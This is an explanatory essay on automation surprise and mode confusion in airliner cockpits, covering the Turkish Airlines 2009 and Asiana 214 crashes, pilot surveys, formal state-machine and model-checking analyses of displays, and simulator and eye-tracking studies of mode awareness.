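On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. One of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had been reading −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) explains that the altimeter did not detect that the reading was faulty, so the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, kept using it.

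The aircraft was above its normal approach path and needed to lose height and speed together. The pilots selected a descent and the engines went to idle, as they expected. But the autothrottle had entered "retard flare" mode, which is meant for the last moments of an automatic landing and normally starts below 27 feet. In this mode it does not maintain the selected speed, and if a pilot pushes the thrust levers forward, it pulls them back. Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the other altimeter, which was correct, and was still flying the aircraft down towards the runway.

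The mode annunciator showed "RETARD". According to Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), the annunciator also shows this word for retard descent, an ordinary mode in which the engines go to idle for a planned descent. The autothrottle normally follows retard descent with a mode that does protect the speed. A pilot who checked the annunciator carefully would have seen a word that matched what he thought he had asked for.

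The one clue was the absence of "MCP SPD" on the annunciator, which should have appeared after the pilots' selection and means that the autothrottle is holding the selected speed. The first officer was flying the 737 for only the seventeenth time, and Dekker thinks he was unlikely to have this knowledge ready. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the type and might have known, but he was also busy instructing.

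The crew had discussed the faulty altimeter. They were using the right-hand autopilot and the right-hand flight control computer, which has its own altimeter. Dekker concludes that their training and manuals would have led them to think this was enough. Those documents did not explain that the autothrottle takes its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot is flying. So the pilots could have recognized that the altimeter was faulty without knowing that the autothrottle depended on it. They also could not find out the active target from the display.

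For about 70 seconds the aircraft did what the pilots wanted. Then its speed fell below the selected 144 knots and kept falling for about another 30 seconds while they finished the landing checklist. To detect the problem, they had to notice that the engines had not sped up and that the mode had not changed. Dekker calls these non-events and argues that they are very hard to detect, especially when the automation has so far behaved as expected. Woods and Sarter observe that the aircraft's behaviour usually reveals a mode problem. This case is an exception, because the aircraft was right to slow down until it reached 144 knots.

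At 460 feet, the control column vibrated to warn the crew of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls at that moment, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The crew got the levers fully forward nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left, too little to recover.

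The Dutch Safety Board commissioned Dekker's report, but he and the Board disagree about the crew. The Board faults them for not monitoring the speed and pitch and for performing the stall recovery incorrectly. It adds that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because airline rules required landing preparations to be finished by then. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that they were rushing. He objects to the manufacturer's advice, as he puts it, to mistrust the machine and stare harder at it, because it leaves in place a design in which a single sensor failure can do this.

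Part of this disagreement is about hindsight. Someone who knows how the flight ended can tell which of the many numbers in the cockpit mattered, so the falling airspeed looks impossible to miss. Dekker also warns that nobody can fully establish from recorded data why people acted as they did, and he admits that his own explanation is open to the same doubt as the Board's. The Board's argument about the 1,000-foot rule depends less on what the pilots were thinking, because abandoning the approach would probably have saved the aircraft whether or not anybody understood the autothrottle.

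Boeing knew of the general danger. In 2004 it had added a warning to a guide that maintenance crews and pilots consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing when a radio altimeter is out of order. The Board asked whether this should also apply to failures in flight. Boeing answered that a checklist requires a failure that the crew can readily identify, and this failure set off no alert. That is a reasonable answer about checklists, but the Board thought Boeing should still have informed pilots about the problem in some other way.

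### Asiana 214 and a thrust mode that ignored speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. About 99% of those on board survived. The NTSB's probable causes include the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed.

Earlier in the approach, the aircraft began to climb unexpectedly, and a pilot moved the thrust to idle to correct it, according to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014). The autothrottle then changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it did not control the speed. GBH also reports the argument that the crew reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep them fast enough to land. The name "HOLD" is unclear because it does not specify what is being held.

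The flight director also played a part, through its effect on the autothrottle rather than through its crossbars. According to NTSB slides, the autothrottle on this aircraft returns to controlling speed when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors are off. The pilot flying called for "flight director off". The usual sequence was to switch both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. On this approach the two were never off at the same time, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. If both had been off even briefly, it would have controlled the airspeed.

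Pilots knew of this sequence as an informal practice, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention it. In this sequence, a switch that appears to control only a display could also affect whether any automatic system was controlling the speed. A pilot might know every mode name on the annunciator and still be unaware of that connection.

At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the throttles at idle. At 90 feet, with the airspeed at 110 knots, the monitoring pilot called out "speed" and added full power for a go-around, but it was too late. No sensor had failed. The pilots again didn't know what target was active, and the autothrottle had no speed target. As at Amsterdam, they were relying on an increase in thrust that never came.

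Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept maintaining the speed in HOLD. The NTSB placed the main responsibility on the crew, but it also named as contributing factors the complexity of these systems and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of them, which made a mode error more likely. The two positions are compatible, because the pilots could have saved the flight by watching the airspeed, and a simpler rule for when the autothrottle controls it would have given them less to remember.

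### How often pilots are surprised

Accident reports do not show how common such misunderstandings are on ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, roughly meaning the wrong speed, height or configuration.

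For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, three surprises a year would be one per hundred flights. If the reviewed cases are typical, such a pilot would have a surprise with an undesired result less than once in three years. Adding these figures across an airline's pilots would overstate the total, because both pilots in a cockpit can report the same event.

The survey suggests that automation surprise is a routine part of the job and that crews nearly always handle it, but it doesn't show that surprises are harmless. At this rate, an airline with 2,000 pilots would have about 6,000 individual experiences of surprise a year, and even a very small proportion of serious ones could matter. A survey of 200 people is also far too small to estimate the risk of outcomes as rare as a crash.

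Another field survey, *Models of Automation surprise*, used pilots' experiences to compare two accounts. One treats a surprise as a lapse by an individual who should have known what the automation was doing. The other treats it as part of sense-making, the continual work of building and revising an explanation of events, which is spread across the crew and their instruments. The data fitted the sense-making account well. This is consistent with Dekker's view that the Amsterdam crew had a coherent explanation of what their aircraft was doing and no early reason to revise it. Individual lapses may still matter, since a distracted pilot will be slower to revise a mistaken explanation.

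In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline to respond to sixteen statements about cockpit automation. The answers were very similar to those Earl Wiener had collected at another airline about ten years earlier. Pilots with more experience of the automation felt more comfortable with it, but they did not necessarily understand it better, since pilots can become comfortable with a system simply because it rarely fails. The officers of the Royal Majesty had come to trust the GPS for much the same reason.

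Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues surveyed 92 pilots about unusual events that cause startle, surprise or both, so their results cannot be compared directly with a rate for automation surprise.

### Events that never enter the count

Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember. Suppose the autopilot is in the wrong mode for five minutes, and an air traffic controller then happens to ask for a change that corrects it. The crew had a mode error but no surprise, so neither a survey nor an incident database will include it. The figure of three a year therefore underestimates how often pilots misunderstand the mode.

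Memory probably distorts the count in both directions. Pilots forget trivial surprises within weeks, which lowers it. Vivid events can seem more recent than they are, so a pilot asked about the past year may include one from two years ago. Pilots are also likely to remember serious events more easily. If so, the true share of surprises that lead to an undesired state is lower than the survey's figure.

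Reports to airlines and authorities capture even less. De Boer and Hurts estimate that events serious enough to report are rarer than surprises in general, and pilots report not all of those. The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to file one and whether pilots fear punishment. If an airline encourages reporting, its count can rise while its flights get safer. A growing number of mode-related reports is therefore weak evidence of a growing problem unless one also knows how reporting has changed.

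Accident reports have the opposite bias. Investigators study a flight because it ended badly, so they find the missed annunciation and the mistaken belief every time, but they do not see the flights on which other crews missed the same annunciation and landed normally. To learn how much a missed mode change adds to the risk, they would need to know how often crews miss mode changes on uneventful flights. The BEA's thirteen cases provide a small part of that comparison for one type of failure. In those cases, the crews who landed safely had also left the flight directors on.

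## What a returning display can and cannot tell an overseer

Accident reports and surveys show that crews miss mode changes, but they rarely establish whether an attentive crew could have caught them. If two states of a machine look exactly alike, even an attentive crew cannot tell them apart. An analyst can therefore answer part of the question by examining the machine and its displays, without observing any pilots.

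### Running the machine and the user side by side

The usual tool is a state machine, a list of the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) uses one to explain an incident in Degani's own car. He was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to keep slowing. Just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it entered a junction, which was luckily empty.

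While a driver's foot is on the accelerator, this system can be switched on with no speed set, or engaged but temporarily overridden. The controls look the same in both states, and the car had no light to show when the system was engaged. If the driver lifts his foot, the car slows down in the first state and holds 40 mph in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't predict which will happen unless he remembers what he did ten miles ago. They argue that a display should make remembering unnecessary.

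Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) give a general version of this analysis in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*. They write down the machine's behaviour, the task, the information on the display, and the user's model of the machine, which they take from manuals and training. They then run the machine and the user's model together on the same events and record every pair of states they can reach. If the machine does something the user's model doesn't include, the model is wrong. If one event can lead to two outcomes that matter for the task, and the user can't tell which to expect, the model or the display leaves out too much.

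For the display, this comes down to a short test. A display is inadequate if two machine states that require different responses look the same to the user. Let *d(s)* be what the display shows in state *s*, and *r(s)* the response that state requires. An adequate display then satisfies

if *d(s)* = *d(t)*, then *r(s)* = *r(t)*

for every pair of states *s* and *t* that the machine can reach. States that require the same response can share a label, so the test also shows how little a display can get away with. One of Degani and colleagues' examples is a machine with three safe states and a dangerous one. The user can always avoid the dangerous state if the display has two labels for the three safe ones. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure that generates interfaces and user manuals, where the earlier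 analysis mainly checked existing ones.

### A flight director with three states

A flight director that holds altitude, vanishes and returns with a climb rate needs only three states:

- **Holding:** the bars are visible and guide the aircraft to its cruising altitude.
- **Absent:** the bars are not visible.
- **Climbing:** the bars are visible and guide the aircraft to a set rate of climb.

When the flight director loses valid inputs while in a hold mode, its guidance disappears. When enough inputs agree again, the guidance returns in a climb mode, and it goes back to the hold mode only if a pilot selects it.

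A pilot might reasonably have a simpler model with only the holding and absent states, in which the return of the bars restores the earlier guidance. If we step through both models together, the pilot's matches the flight director's until the bars return. The flight director is then in the climbing state, but the pilot's model has gone back to holding.

A pilot cannot tell from the crossbars alone whether the active target is an altitude or a climb rate. If the target is 35,000 feet and the aircraft is level at 34,900, the horizontal bar is slightly above centre. It is also slightly above centre if the target is a climb of 1,400 feet per minute and the aircraft is climbing at 1,000. The vertical bar looks the same in both cases because the lateral mode is the same.

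| | Holding | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar | Slightly above centre | Slightly above centre |
| Mode annunciator | Altitude mode | Vertical speed mode |
| Result of following the bar | Regains 100 feet and levels off | Keeps climbing |
| Right response near the aircraft's ceiling | Follow the bar | Stop following it and choose another target |

The crossbars therefore fail the test, but the crossbars and the annunciator together pass it.

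A pilot could sometimes work out the mode from the altimeter. If the aircraft is at 37,000 feet and the bar still indicates more nose-up, the flight director is not guiding the aircraft to hold 35,000. But the pilot has to remember the old target and infer the mode from the bar while flying by hand, and even this may not work close to the old altitude.

On flight 447 the bars also returned once in an altitude mode. In a model that includes that return, the same event can lead to either mode, so even a pilot who knew the system well would still have had to read the annunciator to tell which mode was active.

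### When the annunciator is ambiguous too

Some annunciators also fail to distinguish between modes. The word "RETARD" in the Turkish Airlines cockpit stood for two modes with very different consequences. Degani and colleagues mapped the autopilot of a modern airliner in a long series of simulator flights and found a similar problem.

This autopilot's vertical speed mode has two versions. In one, the aircraft climbs to the altitude the pilot has selected and levels off. In the other, it climbs with no altitude limit. The annunciator reads the same for both, and the pilot can tell them apart only by comparing the selected altitude with the current one. According to Degani and colleagues, many pilots do not know this.

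Another ambiguity is worse because the pilot cannot resolve it from any instrument. As the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot begins to level off. If the pilot of a climbing aircraft then selects a new altitude, the autopilot will capture it if it is above the height at which the levelling-off began. If it is below that height, the aircraft climbs without limit. No display shows that height, so for some settings the pilot cannot predict what the aircraft will do. According to a simpler rule in the training manual, any setting below the aircraft's present altitude cancels the capture. This is wrong for settings between the height at which the levelling-off began and the present altitude.

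Degani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a pilot's report to NASA. The crew was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already levelling off, and when the first officer selected 24,000, the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 27,000 to 28,500 feet would have taken about five minutes.

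The crew already had enough information to work out that the autopilot would not capture 24,000 feet. That altitude was far below the aircraft, so even the manual's simplified rule gave the correct answer. The hidden height was therefore probably not the problem, though a better display might have helped the crew notice what would happen.

### Searching every sequence of events

An analyst can compare a few states by hand, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu note in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that failures in such systems are hard to anticipate because they come from unexpected interactions between the parts. Model checking addresses this by using a program to explore every state a model can reach.

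*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. A crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so the aircraft should have levelled off there. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered its capture mode, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft went through its assigned altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

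Rushby's model of the autopilot tracks which of four vertical modes is active and whether capture is armed. His model of the pilot tracks only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. The two models agree if the pilot expects this exactly when capture is armed or already under way. On a 1990s computer, the program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks the agreement, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. This is essentially what happened in the simulator.

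The program's results on a proposed repair are more impressive than its detection of a problem that was already known. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft had levelled off. When Rushby added their repair to his model, the program found a new mismatch, in which selecting altitude hold disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. He changed that too, and the program found another mismatch, involving a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatches.

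Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, and the program found them in a fraction of a second. Rushby says he doesn't know whether his model matches the real autopilot, so his results demonstrate a method and should not be taken as findings about that aircraft.

The same method can be used before any accident. Rushby suggests writing an instruction manual as a state machine and checking it against the device, or checking a pilot's model of one aircraft against another aircraft the pilot is about to fly. If even the simplest adequate model of a device needs a great many states, the device may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

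### What these proofs assume about people

Model checking can prove that no sequence of events in a model leads to a given mismatch. How well the proof applies to a real cockpit depends on how accurately the model represents the machine and, even more, the pilot.

Rushby does not claim to know what any particular pilot thinks. He argues that he doesn't need to, because he is looking for design errors, and a design that conflicts with a plausible expectation deserves attention whoever holds it. This is a good reason to take the mismatches he finds seriously, but it is less helpful when the program finds none, since real pilots may have other expectations. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and refine them step by step, but concludes that extracting an accurate model from a person is still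 difficult.

Memory lapses are easier to include. Rushby added a rule, "whoops", that could make the pilot misremember at any moment whether capture was armed, and the program found many errors. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. Despite the memory lapses, the pilot's expectation was now correct after every action.

The result depends on the pilot looking at the light every time. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not cover excessive demands on attention or trouble recalling the right mental model. A flight director with an annunciator could pass an equivalent check because the simulated pilot reads the annunciator whenever the rules require it. The pilot flying on flight 447 had to read the annunciator while controlling the roll and hearing alarms.

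Rushby's check also covers only the moments after the pilot acts. The pilot's expectation can still be wrong between actions, and Rushby treats this as unimportant because it doesn't lead to a surprise about any action. That may be fair for a person pressing buttons, but it is less convincing for someone who follows a flight director continuously or waits for an aircraft to level off by itself, because the mistake can then be a failure to act.

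In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulated agents to look for automation surprises early in design. A simulation can follow how events unfold over time, but it tries only some of the possible sequences.

### How much the return of the bars proves

The return of the bars is evidence that the inputs are valid, because the computers withhold guidance when they detect bad inputs. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should raise the probability that the inputs are valid. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured on any aircraft.

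Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the inputs are valid. If they are valid, the bars are visible with probability 0.95. If they are invalid, the computers sometimes fail to notice, and the bars are visible with probability 0.2. Once the bars appear, the chance that the inputs are valid is

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 0.83.

This is a useful improvement, but it still leaves about a one in six chance that the guidance rests on bad data. If sensors tend to fail together, invalid inputs will get past the computers more often. With a probability of 0.6 in place of 0.2, the result is

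0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 0.61.

The pilot then learns very little from the return of the bars. The value of this evidence depends mostly on how rarely the bars appear when the inputs are bad. Raising the 0.95 to 1 would leave the first result at 0.83.

The starting estimate matters as well:

| Estimate before the bars return | If bars appear on 20% of invalid inputs | If bars appear on 60% of invalid inputs |
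|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

A pilot who has just seen the bars vanish has reason to start with a low estimate that the inputs are valid, because the disappearance is evidence of a fault. With the 0.2 figure, the bars are absent 80% of the time when the inputs are invalid and 5% of the time when they are valid, so a disappearance is 16 times as likely with invalid inputs. If the inputs stayed either valid or invalid, one disappearance followed by one return would lower an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.23. But ice comes and goes, so the inputs can change, and the right estimate is probably between 0.23 and 0.83. It should rise the longer the bars stay on.

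A pilot should be less confident in guidance bars that keep flickering than in bars that never vanished. Someone who mistakenly counted each return as new confirmation and ignored the gaps would raise their confidence from 0.5 to 0.83, then 0.96, then 0.99 after three returns.

### Why agreeing sensors can both be wrong

The A330's computers can only compare the measured speeds with one another, so they can accept two false speeds that have similar errors. Suppose two blocked probes each give a false speed that is equally likely to be anywhere in the same 100-knot range, and the computers accept two speeds that are within 10 knots of each other. If the errors are unrelated, the probability that the speeds match is 0.19, or about 0.2. Now suppose that in half of all cases the same ice blocks both probes in the same way, so that their readings match. The probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19,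 or about 0.6. Agreement is then much weaker evidence that the speeds are correct, even though the computers apply the same rule.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up. The Royal Majesty's position check had the same weakness.

Adding a third probe of the same type helps if only one fails, because the two good ones outvote it. If all three ice up, the extra probe doesn't help and can make things worse, because there are now three pairs that could agree by chance. With three unrelated false speeds in the example above, the chance that at least two match is about 49%. Requiring the readings to keep agreeing for some time would screen out some of these coincidences, but not matching errors from two probes blocked in the same way. A better check compares the probes with something that ice can't affect in the same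 way, such as GPS ground speed, although wind makes that comparison inexact.

The computers check the inputs but not the target, so even perfect sensors would not establish whether the target suits the situation. A pilot who is certain of the inputs and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the target is suitable has no reason to change that estimate when the bars return. If the chance that the inputs are valid is only 0.83, and this is independent of whether the target is suitable, the chance that both are right is about 0.41.

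### Systems that learn

Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to systems that change with experience. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental aid for pilots flying in cities, where tall buildings can disturb GPS. The aid compares the GPS position with positions from lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and from inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion. The three work differently, so a single cause is less likely to corrupt them all. The scenario still assumes that lidar and the inertial sensors are more reliable than GPS.

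When the positions differ, the aid can alert the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that the sensor is unreliable. The aid learns from these answers when this pilot wants to be alerted to moderate errors. It always alerts the pilot to the most serious errors and never to normal variation.

Ganeriwala and colleagues wrote a formal contract for each part of the system, including the pilot, stating how that part will behave as long as certain assumptions hold. When they dropped the assumption that the pilot responds to alerts, their software found a two-step failure. The aid classifies the current sensor as unreliable while a reliable one is available, the pilot doesn't respond, and the aid keeps using the unreliable sensor.

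Their design also lets the aid switch sensors by itself if the pilot hasn't responded within five seconds and the error is in the serious range. This addresses part of the failure, but it introduces an indirect mode change, and a busy pilot may not notice that the position now comes from a different source.

The formal model covers the messages between pilot and aid but not the learning algorithm. It requires an alert for a serious error, for example, but does not specify how much a pilot's disagreement should reduce future alerts about moderate ones. A pilot who often dismissed those alerts could end up with an aid that rarely gives them, and the proof would still hold.

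*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies learning to the model of the person instead. It starts from a cognitive architecture, which is a computer model of human thinking, and learns a simpler state machine from it. It uses the state machine to decide when the person and the automation should each have control, then tests the resulting control strategy in simulation. Any failure in simulation is used to correct both the state machine and the strategy. The learned model could be a more realistic replacement for the hand-written pilot model in Rushby's method, but only if the cognitive architecture behaves like a real pilot.

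## Simulator and eye-tracking studies of mode awareness

Rushby's proof that a light can keep a pilot's expectations correct holds only if the pilot looks at the light every time. In a simulator, researchers can measure how often real pilots look. They can change the mode at a chosen moment, record who notices, and compare what each pilot believed with what the aircraft was doing. The main studies had only 12 to 20 pilots each, so their percentages are rough.

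### What Boeing 737 pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for an experiment they reported in 1993. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 for an airline, and six had nearly finished training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer noted what the pilot did. The researchers asked questions in quiet moments and told the pilots not to hurry.

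Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, three of which tested mode awareness and four of which tested knowledge of how the system works.

One of the seven was an abandoned take-off. Early in the take-off run, the 737's autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward, and below 64 knots it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it switches to a mode that lets the pilot move them freely. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. A correct answer had to include disconnecting the autothrottle, which 16 of the 20 pilots left out.

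When the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly, three of the sixteen realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". One of the four who had answered correctly thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Sarter and Woods conclude that 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, and that three more had "inert knowledge", meaning they understood it but failed to apply what they knew.

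The pilots described an abandoned take-off rather than performing one. In a real one, the levers might move under their hands and remind them. But the pilots also had time to think, which they would not have on a runway.

Another question concerned a mode reversion. If a 737 pilot in vertical speed mode selects too steep a climb, the computer automatically switches to a mode that maintains a safe airspeed. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots were unable to say what would happen. To judge whether a target is suitable, a pilot needs to know whether the system will abandon a dangerous climb or keep directing the pilot to fly it, as the flight director did on flight 447.

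Eight pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment also engaged the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend. The Dutch pilots in De Boer and Hurts's survey reported only about three surprises a year. The difference arises because Sarter and Woods designed their scenario to provoke such problems, which are rare on ordinary flights.

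Experience helped, but the trainees and experienced pilots differed greatly on only three tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few methods they understand well, and may never meet a situation that would expose a gap in their knowledge.

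### When the bars vanished

In the same experiment, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glideslope pointer and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument.

Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the guidance had disappeared. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers 3,000 feet in a little over four minutes, so a delay that long takes up most of an approach. Sarter and Woods conclude that making something disappear may be a poor way to signal a fault.

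This supports the BEA's doubt about whether the crew of flight 447 noticed their bars disappear and return. The evidence is thin, though. Nobody timed the delays, and the experiment had no eye tracker, so the remark that the pilots were looking directly at the display is an observer's judgment. The figures for what pilots knew about the failure also suggest that not everyone took part in this test. Fifty-four per cent correctly described the consequences, 15% knew how they would differ below 1,500 feet, and 23% could answer neither question. These percentages fit a group of 13 but not one of 20.

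Woods and Sarter later ran a full-mission simulator study on the Airbus A320. Looking back over their work, they describe the evidence as a funnel. Full-mission simulations reveal many problems between crews and automation. The same problems occur now and then on ordinary flights, mostly without harm, and a small number contribute to accidents. The proportion of pilots who fail a simulator test is therefore a poor guide to how often pilots fail in service, but it helps show what they misunderstand.

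### Looking at the annunciator without acting on it

An observer can't reliably tell where a pilot is looking, so later researchers used eye trackers, which record where the eyes rest and for how long. In *What's it doing now?* (2000), Randall Mumaw, then a human-factors specialist at Boeing, describes an experiment he was running with Sarter, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues from NASA. The team wanted to know whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation.

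The participants were 10 captains and 10 first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with a member of the research team in the other pilot's seat. The researchers changed the runway and altitude restrictions, had controllers direct the aircraft off its programmed route, and removed the glideslope indications. They also altered the mode annunciator, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle mode, to see whether the pilots noticed. After the flight, they tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

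The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself.

Pilots can look at an unsuitable mode on the annunciator and still not correct it. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes an event in which researchers put the aircraft in a vertical navigation mode, labelled VNAV ALT, that would keep it at cruising altitude when it should start down. To descend on time, the pilot had to get it into the mode labelled VNAV PTH. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure of this in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the unsuitable mode on the annunciator but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised.

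The remaining seven presumably never looked. If the four successful pilots did look, then 13 of the 20 saw the wrong mode, but only four of those 13, about 31%, corrected it. If the other seven had also looked and acted at the same rate, about two more pilots would have descended on time, for a total of six. If instead every pilot who looked had understood the mode and acted on it, 13 would have descended on time. In this case, better understanding would probably have helped more pilots than more frequent looking.

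That calculation is rough because it assumes no differences among the pilots who looked. The four who succeeded may have known in advance which mode they needed, in which case they would have checked for it regardless of what the annunciator showed. The sample is also small, and with four successes out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 8% to about 42%.

The nine who looked and did nothing may have failed in different ways. Some may have seen "VNAV" and not taken in the second part of the label. Others may have read the whole label without knowing that this mode would prevent the descent. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open. The distinction matters when a pilot's flight director comes back in a new mode, because reading "vertical speed" helps only if the pilot also understands that the aircraft may climb past its old altitude.

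A pilot who has just pressed a button and seen the aircraft respond loses little by not reading the mode label on the annunciator.

### Aircraft behaviour as a warning

Pilots who pay more attention to speed, height and descent rate than to the annunciator might still notice a wrong mode soon enough from those values. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this using the confusion between descent angle and descent rate. Airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by commanding a flight path angle, with conventional displays and a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's forward view. On one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode, which made the aircraft descend much too fast.

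Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had departed significantly from its approach path. The test was hard because the pilots had asked for the correct mode and had no reason to suspect that the aircraft was in another. An indirect mode change looks the same to a crew. Woods and Sarter observe that pilots usually notice a mode problem from the aircraft's behaviour, and this experiment confirms their warning that pilots may notice it late.

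### Whether a second pilot helps

In most of these experiments, one pilot flew while an instructor or researcher sat in the other seat. Airline cockpits have two pilots, so one may catch a change the other misses. For example, if each independently missed one change in three, both would miss only one in nine.

In practice, the two pilots' misses are unlikely to be independent. Both pilots learn from the same manuals, hear the same alarms and get busy at the same time. One pilot may also be occupied with another task, as in a captain's report reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation. The first officer had selected 6,100 feet and a descent mode that ignored later altitude restrictions. The captain was checking the flight management computer's programming and the aircraft's position at the time. The aircraft was supposed to cross the next point at 10,000 feet or higher, but it had reached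 about 9,400 feet when the captain told the first officer to pull up.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker studied complete crews with eye trackers in 2006 and found that the crews kept track of the autopilot in a variety of ways and relied little on the annunciator. A pilot who doesn't look at the annunciator may still know the mode from having selected it, from a colleague's callout, or from the way the aircraft is moving. But memory and callouts work best for modes that somebody chose. When the system changes mode by itself, the crew has no selection to remember, and nobody will call out the change unless one of them has read it.

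A European research project also put complete Dutch crews in a moving simulator. In *Full-scale simulator experiment*, Zon, Neary and colleagues (2003) describe measures of shared situation awareness, which they define as how far crew members agree in their changing assessments of what is happening. Agreement between pilots is easier to measure than the accuracy of their beliefs, but it is a less useful sign of safety because a crew can agree and still be wrong, as the officers of the Royal Majesty were about their ship's position.

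### What an eye tracker can measure

An eye tracker records where a pilot's eyes point, and researchers have to infer everything else. The simplest measure is the share of time the pilot spends looking at each instrument. This average doesn't show whether the pilot looked at the right moment, so Mumaw and Billman recommend also recording looks that follow a particular event, such as whether the pilot looked at the autothrottle mode after the autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped controlling the airspeed. Another measure is the longest time a pilot goes without looking at an instrument.

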